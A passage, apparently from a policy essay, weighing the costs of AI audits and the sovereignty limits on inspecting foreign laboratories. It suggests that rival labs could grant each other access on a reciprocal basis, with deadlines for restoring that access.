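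Cost is a more serious obstacle for ordinary firms than for large laboratories. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit of an AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and a level 3 or 4 audit several million dollars a year. Even a level 1 audit would add $24 to $48 to the cost of each of the firm's 12,500 contracts. A regulator could instead trace a handful of contracts a year and visit one office, and search more widely only at firms where those checks found something. For a laboratory whose training decisions could affect millions of people, several million dollars a year seems reasonable, although there may not be enough qualified auditors to do the work.

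Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer. A national regulator can obtain a legal right to enter a company's offices, but it cannot obtain one to enter another state's laboratories without that state's consent. The IAEA's statute requires it to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States", and a state can stop cooperating. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). Managed access, which can reassure a state that inspectors will not learn its secrets, cannot make a state admit them once it has something to hide.

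If the two laboratories with an agreement about training changes were in rival states, each could agree to comply only while it had access to the other. A laboratory that expelled the inspectors would then free its rival from the agreement, and would have to weigh that against whatever it wanted to conceal. This works better if the agreement sets a deadline for restoring access, because otherwise a laboratory could keep postponing a visit until it had moved a system elsewhere.
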